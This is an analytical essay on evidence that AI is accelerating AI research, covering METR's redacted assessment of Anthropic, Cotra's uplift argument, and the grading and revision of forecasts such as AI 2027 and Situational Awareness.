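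It is also unclear what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict interpretation, in which the company would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. It calls a 4x uplift in this sense very unlikely. Counting output doesn't resolve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

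Lifland and his co-authors argue that biased surveys can still reveal a trend. If staff always exaggerate the effect of AI by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right. They measure the effect as uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means no effect. In the Anthropic surveys, this rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the trend in Anthropic's models.

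This works only for that kind of bias. Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were about 1.2 times as fast with AI when they were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff did the same, the true figures would be 0.9x and 2.9x. AI would then have gone from slowing them down slightly to speeding them up a lot, and uplift minus 1 would have no doubling time because it started below zero. The surveys are good evidence that uplift rose a lot, but poor evidence of its level or how quickly it doubles.

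### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of the pace of progress inside a leading AI company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

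Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---:|
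| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

The estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year. But the 95% interval is too narrow, because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the way METR built the scale (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well, which is an example of Lewis's problem.

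METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which makes any later acceleration look larger.

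METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and moved their forecasts earlier because of it.

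The interviews suggest that AI played a large role in the speed-up, but they don't establish how large. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". So far, AI has mostly made human researchers faster, whereas Good's argument requires machines that do the designing.

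### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, since a list of what sped up one company's research would be useful to its rivals, but without the evidence, outsiders must largely take METR's word for the conclusion.

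A public test should let a sceptic repeat the calculation and get a different answer if the claim is wrong. Outsiders can partly do this with scores for released models, but those scores provide less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because METR's reasons for it are redacted. Even the redacted evidence was not decisive, since METR says much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

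Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI only as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

METR had some independence. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also reported that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that someone else had reviewed that person's work. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. Its report is better evidence than a company's description of itself, but weaker than a study other people could repeat. Anthropic could strengthen this evidence with little harm to its business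 by agreeing to publish the redacted measurements after a fixed delay, when they would be less useful to competitors.

The secrecy matters more because Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock market filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The threshold is a useful criterion for resolving forecasts, but METR's figure doesn't show whether it has been met, because METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025 rather than the fastest earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

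### Cotra's inference from progress to uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the policy's condition has already been met. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Cotra's main argument is that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers roughly ten times as fast. The argument has three steps:

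1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for total progress to double. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments is unchanged, the pace rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers must therefore be 4 to 9 times as fast.
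3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need even more uplift to keep up the same pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10x.

The industry-wide figures given earlier support the first step well. Effective compute doubles 4.9 times a year, with 2.3 of those doublings coming from computation and 2.6 from algorithms. Twice that pace is 9.8 doublings a year. If computation still supplies 2.3 of them, algorithms must supply 7.5, which is 2.9 times as many as before. The factor would be smaller at a company that gets more of its progress from algorithms, as Jared Kaplan says Anthropic recently has. If algorithms normally supplied 80% of progress, they would need to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall pace.

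The second step is less certain because it depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. The next table gives the uplift needed under different assumptions, including the elasticities of substitution from the previous section.

| Assumption about researchers and computers | Uplift needed for algorithms to improve twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal importance, elasticity 2.58 | 3.2x | 5.8x |
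| Equal importance, elasticity 1 (Cotra) | 4x | 9x |
| Equal importance, elasticity 0.83 | 4.5x | 12x |
| Computers two-thirds of research, elasticity 1 | 8x | 27x |
| Equal importance, elasticity 0.5 | No uplift is enough | No uplift is enough |

Uplift is well above 2x in every row, so Cotra's general conclusion doesn't depend on the exact model. If METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, computing power for experiments can't be as strict a bottleneck as the elasticity of 0.5 in the last row implies. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the same conclusion, but adds that computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he had always considered more likely.

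The third step needs a larger correction than Cotra gives it, at least if the acceleration has lasted long. Suppose algorithms improve twice as fast as they used to and *r*, the returns to research, is 1.6, which corresponds to sixfold yearly gains in efficiency. Researchers would then need to be 4 times as fast at first, 7 times after three months, 12 times after six months and 38 times after a year. Cotra's 10x therefore fits about five months of AI-driven acceleration rather than the whole year since October 2025. METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 makes the shorter period more plausible.

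The most important uncertainty is Cotra's starting number, which is how much faster total progress has become. If total progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the first two steps give an uplift of about 2x. If it is three times as fast, they give 16x. Neither pace would have surprised METR. New training methods may also have made progress easier for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, in which case the uplift to researchers could be smaller than these estimates.

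Cotra notes that 10x matches the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two figures measure different things. Cotra means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they lived ten days for each day that passed in the outside world. Staff were asked about their own work and may have had in mind only the parts where AI helps. If AI made 80% of a job 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 3.75 times as fast. The polls are also subject to the biases of self-reports.

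An uplift between 2x and 10x seems easier to defend than one of 10x. Even 2x would be well above the 1.04x to 1.2x in METR's second trial, although the people and AI models were different.

### One jump or compounding acceleration

If progress doubles in a year, that could be the start of an intelligence explosion or the result of a single improvement. The next table uses invented figures to show three ways a capability index could rise 32 points in a year when it had been rising 16 points a year.

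| Half-year | One-time jump | Lasting faster pace | Compounding acceleration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Second | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Third | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Fourth | 8 | 16 | 37 |

The three patterns produce the same total gain in the first year, but in the second year a one-time jump produces a gain of 16 points, a lasting faster pace 32, and compounding acceleration 64. METR's data on unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump, but they can't yet distinguish a lasting faster pace from compounding acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled again by October 2027, it would be about 3.8 times the old rate, well above the present interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Detecting that difference would require hard enough benchmarks, and METR notes that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to the maximum.

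AI progress has had a lasting change of pace before. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error. They happened without AI taking over research. A forecast that assumed the acceleration would keep compounding would have predicted far too much progress for 2025. Another new method could have had a similar effect in late 2025.

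The cause of an acceleration also affects how long it should last. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, progress would jump, then slowly return to its old pace as ideas got harder to find. With Cotra's equal weights and an *r* of 1.6, the company would end up about 2.7 doublings of algorithmic efficiency ahead, or roughly one year of progress at the old rate. A pace that stays at twice the old rate through 2027, without faster growth in computing or staff, would therefore suggest uplift was still rising. A pace that keeps increasing would suggest uplift was rising fast enough to overcome diminishing returns.

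Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links that researchers could measure separately. Better models must make research labour more productive, the extra labour must increase total research effort despite limited computing power, and the extra effort must produce better models. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that the first link is stronger than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about the other two and still considers an explosion "far from inevitable". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

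A company could test the whole feedback loop by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one for a few months, then comparing the improvements each group finds. If each new model increased research output by a larger factor than the last, for the same gain in ECI and with the same computers, the feedback would be getting stronger. If the factor shrank, the acceleration would probably fade. Teams given the older model would complain, as METR's developers did, but employees would find it harder than volunteers to leave their least favourite tasks out of the study.

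Models' performance on judgement tasks would be another sign of whether acceleration will compound. As programming gets faster, researchers spend more of their time deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and the models in METR's November update were still poor at this work. If the tests that models design remain useless while their coding scores rise, human judgement will limit how much further research can speed up. If METR's staff start using tests designed by models, compounding acceleration will become considerably more likely.

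## Grading a forecast before its final date

Forecasters who described the steps leading to an intelligence explosion, and not only the explosion itself, have already made predictions about the present. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did this in unusual detail in *AI 2027*. Their scenario, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", so they included figures for test scores, revenue, computing power and the speed of research along the way.

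### From a dated path to a new date

The authors, most of whom work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, test the scenario in four steps:

1. Write down a detailed path with dates.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path and, if so, how fast.
4. Move the remaining dates to match.

The third step uses a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1x means events are on schedule, and 0.5x means they are moving half as fast as predicted.

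For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the actual best score as 74.5%. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of 13, a multiplier of 0.19x. The result depends on when the forecast is checked. By the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, a gain of 8.9 points in nine months. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario predicted a gain of 2.6 points a month and the actual gain was 1.0, which gives a multiplier of 0.38x.

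For other quantities, it is easier to compare times. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in about October. The increase took around six months instead of two and a half, so the multiplier is about 0.4x.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. They rescale a date in the scenario by dividing the time between April 2025 and that date by the pace. The scenario had coding fully automated 1.75 years after April 2025. Dividing 1.75 by 0.65 gives 2.7 years, which moves full automation to the end of 2027. The table applies the same calculation to other grades.

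| Pace | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

This assumes that the pace stays the same, which the authors doubted because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years. When they included this slowdown in their forecasting model, the period from automated coding to superintelligence moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

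The calculation also assumes that the explosion will happen. All the predictions whose dates have passed describe the years before it, when the scenario differs from ordinary progress mainly in speed. Someone who expects AI research to run into diminishing returns in 2028 could accept a grade of 75% for 2025 and 2026 without changing their mind.

### What goes into the average

The February grade of about 65% comes from averaging categories of prediction, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged 100%, the other eight averaged 53%.

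Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category average because they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. That is a good reason, and they published both results. But the choice matters because a pace of 84% would put automated coding in about May 2027 instead of December.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 from the list. Dropping outdated predictions can be reasonable when measuring how fast AI is progressing now. The SWE-bench prediction had no later target, so its 0.19x would have pulled down every future average however fast AI improved.

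However, removing a bad score raises the average even if nothing else changes. If five categories average 65% and one of them is at 19%, the other four average 76.5%. Dropping the worst category would therefore raise the average about as much as it rose between February and August. In this case the effect was probably smaller, because the authors also dropped computing predictions that had mostly come true, and AI companies' revenue had grown quickly in the meantime. Graders can remove the doubt by publishing each new grade for both the old and new lists.

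The forecasters' largest error was about public attention to AI, which they had measured with a survey question. They later wondered whether they should have picked a different measure. A different one may have been better, but they would have needed to choose it before seeing the results.

An error in one of the forecasters' graphs left two schedules to grade against. They had published a curve showing how METR's time horizon would grow before an intelligence explosion in 2027. They drew it by making each doubling 15% shorter than the last, a shortcut that didn't match the typical output of their forecasting model. By February 2026, the 80% time horizon had grown at 0.66x the pace of the curve, well behind schedule, but at 1.04x the pace of a central run of the model, slightly ahead. The forecasters admitted the mistake and reported both figures. I would be inclined to grade forecasters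 on the graph they published, but the model was public too.

A forecast's grade can depend heavily on which model's path is used. At the scenario's speed, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026 in the scenario's original model and about a year in its newer one. Both paths lead to automated coding at around the same time, but a grader could judge the same AI system to be on schedule using the original path and about 17 times too weak using the newer one.

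Revising the starting point can also distort a grade. In both gradings, uplift to AI research was behind schedule, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. Suppose they first estimated 1.2x and later revised that to 1.05x. If uplift has now reached 1.2x, AI has become more useful, but a grade measured from the original starting point would show no progress.

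### Authors grading themselves

Kurzweil gave himself 86% on predictions that volunteers scored at 42%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast less generously. One reader of their February post would have guessed that progress was running at 75–80% of the forecast pace, but called their lower figure fair. Numerical predictions helped, because a test score leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase like "commonly embedded in clothing".

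The authors had more freedom in grading the predictions without numbers, most of which they judged to be on schedule. They marked as correct the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them once, but a reader objected that "frequently" could mean every day or every week. The authors admitted that another success, a passage on training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. They also recorded some failures. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but the authors thought the real leader was at most two months ahead.

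The chapter on mid-2026 was the least accurate. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making the acquisition of computing power a high priority, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of either. Nardo found that *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, was also weaker on politics than on technology. A pace multiplier doesn't help with such failures, because a government that hasn't merged its AI projects may do so later or never.

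Grading a forecast also depends on what the forecasters originally believed. In November 2025 the scenario's authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can be years apart. If someone gives 5% to 2026, 16% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years, their mode is 2027 but their median is 2030.

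Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Reaching that milestone at the start of 2030 instead of 2027 would mean progress at 1.75/4.75, or 37%, of the scenario's pace. By this measure, a grade of 65% means that AI was progressing more slowly than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected. The measure is rough because a forecaster with a late median may expect normal progress until an obstacle near the end.

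The scenario may also be too fast because it was written one period at a time until it reached an ending. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking six. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will produce a story that lasts ten months. The average length is 20 months, and the chance of no delays is only 11%.

Other people's forecasts provide a baseline. Todd found that AI company leaders, unlike most forecasters, expected slightly too much progress over the 18 months to October 2026. A good rule for readers would have been to assume that anything those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months, or 33% to 100% of the promised pace. The scenario's grades all fall within that range.

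### Outside graders

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were about one month behind the scenario, with everything predicted for August 2025 essentially true by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had therefore taken six months, or 83% of the predicted pace. That estimate was too high, since SWE-bench scores had not reached the predicted 85% by December.

An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In one 2026 count, 14 were confirmed, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the total, or 87% if we leave out the last two groups. Neither figure can be compared with a pace of 65%, because a prediction can be confirmed late, and "on track" is itself a forecast.

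The tracker showed that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late but several about security were ahead of schedule, a difference that an average would hide. In the scenario, AI becomes an expert hacker in early 2027. About a year before that, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws.

People have graded Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* in a similar way. It came out in June 2024 and predicted human-level AI by 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion. A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of its eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The three on track covered the models' abilities, growth in effective compute, and investment. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind the best models, but they were only three to six months behind.

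The scorecard also stated in advance what would change some of its verdicts, a good practice that more graders should adopt. For example, the prediction about free models would become open again if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two generations in a row.

Another evaluation, from March 2026, listed revenue as the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and the most generous current figure was $60 billion. In July the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion, which meets the prediction only if the money didn't have to come from a single company. But when revenue grows fivefold a year, it makes up a 40% shortfall in less than four months, so a grader should be slow to call such a shortfall a miss before the forecast's date.

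All three outside projects used AI to gather evidence, and Claude did most of the analysis in the March evaluation. If the models miss the same things, agreement between the graders is weaker evidence that the grades are correct than it seems.

### The reversal of November 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the project's April 2025 model had. Most of the change came from modelling AI's effect on research differently, not from new evidence about AI. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date earlier, reversing part of the delay.

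| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second milestone is harder to reach, so the forecast dates moved further in November than the table shows.

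New measurements prompted much of the April revision, but some of it came from judgement. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this to one year. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

In August the authors added a simpler method, based on coding uplift. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2x), that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If the current uplift were 1.04x, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

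Methods based on time horizons and revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence. The agreement was weak evidence because the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased. They abandoned those dates less than three months later.

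The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7x speed-up from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the scenario doesn't reach that level until about five months later. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every intellectual task before 2028.

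The 1.7x speed-up refers to all progress, including what comes from more computers. On the industry-wide figures for effective compute used earlier, software progress alone would have to be about 2.3 times as fast to produce it. That would be ahead of the scenario, which had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

By the same calculation, the scenario's 1.9x for software is about 1.5x for overall progress. METR's range for the total speed-up is 1.3x to 3x. If AI still accounts for 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be 1.24x at the bottom of that range, which would put events behind the scenario, and 2.6x at the top. The claim that events are five months ahead therefore depends on where in the range the true figure lies.

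### Fitting a model to one report

To turn the new estimate into dates, the forecasters used their existing model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions about AI research. They kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up of progress matched 1.7x in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later, because rising from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower growth than in most of the runs they had kept.

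They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 |
| Steady improvement in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

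Filtering on 1.7x treats an uncertain estimate as a fact, although filtering is a standard way to update a model. Suppose someone fully trusted the model and so gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance. To reach even odds, they would need METR's report to be 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without one. If it were only five times as likely, they should raise their estimate to 17%.

If the surprise shows that the model was wrong, nobody should trust its 4%, but the runs that survive the filter are also suspect because they come from the same model and rely on its most extreme assumptions. The authors looked for the flaw in the model and reached no strong conclusions.

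The simpler methods avoid this problem, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent checks. The redactions make the estimate hard to assess, and so does the evidence itself, which METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret. If the estimate is wrong, outsiders may not find out until the predicted dates have passed.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but was puzzled that they had needed METR to persuade them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. An outside assessment adds some evidence, but Mowshowitz is right that one report should rarely move a forecast this far if the forecaster has weighed earlier evidence properly.

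### Forecasts for a world without a slowdown

Until August 2026, the authors had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down. Their published notes implied that the dates did, but some of the authors had assumed the opposite. They then decided that all future forecasts would assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative.

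Assuming no slowdown makes a forecast clearer about technology but less useful for predicting what will happen. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Switching between the 60% forecast and the 45% forecast would look like a 15-point change of mind, even though the person had learned nothing new.

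The forecasters could also use the condition as an excuse if the predicted events don't happen in 2027. Their November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and people could argue about whether a pause of a few weeks at one company is substantial. The forecasters could prevent this argument by promising to move every date back by the length of any pause, and to declare the forecast void only if the pauses total more than six months.

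### What sceptics expect

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the argument. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but think a lack of data from other fields will then slow AI down. METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and include no evidence on whether that will happen, so they give these people little reason to change their dates for superintelligence.

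*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the tasks AI completes in the scenario are more than 100 times as long as those it completes inside either company. Estimates based on METR's tests put task lengths at 33 to 41 times the companies' figures, so most of the gap is between tests and real work rather than between the scenario and the tests. This seriously challenges forecasts that treat time horizons as a measure of research ability, but it is less of a challenge to METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which doesn't depend on time horizons.

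Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off an explosion within three years by improving its own software on a fixed stock of computers, because Erdil considers the evidence that this feedback loop would continue too thin. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. If we use 20% for Erdil and 50% for Kokotajlo, an explosion within three years would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 2.5 to 1, and no explosion would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1.

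Erdil's dates have moved too. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about another 30 years, or until around 2055. The two forecasts differ by roughly 15 years and were made less than two years apart, though their milestones may not be identical.

For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.
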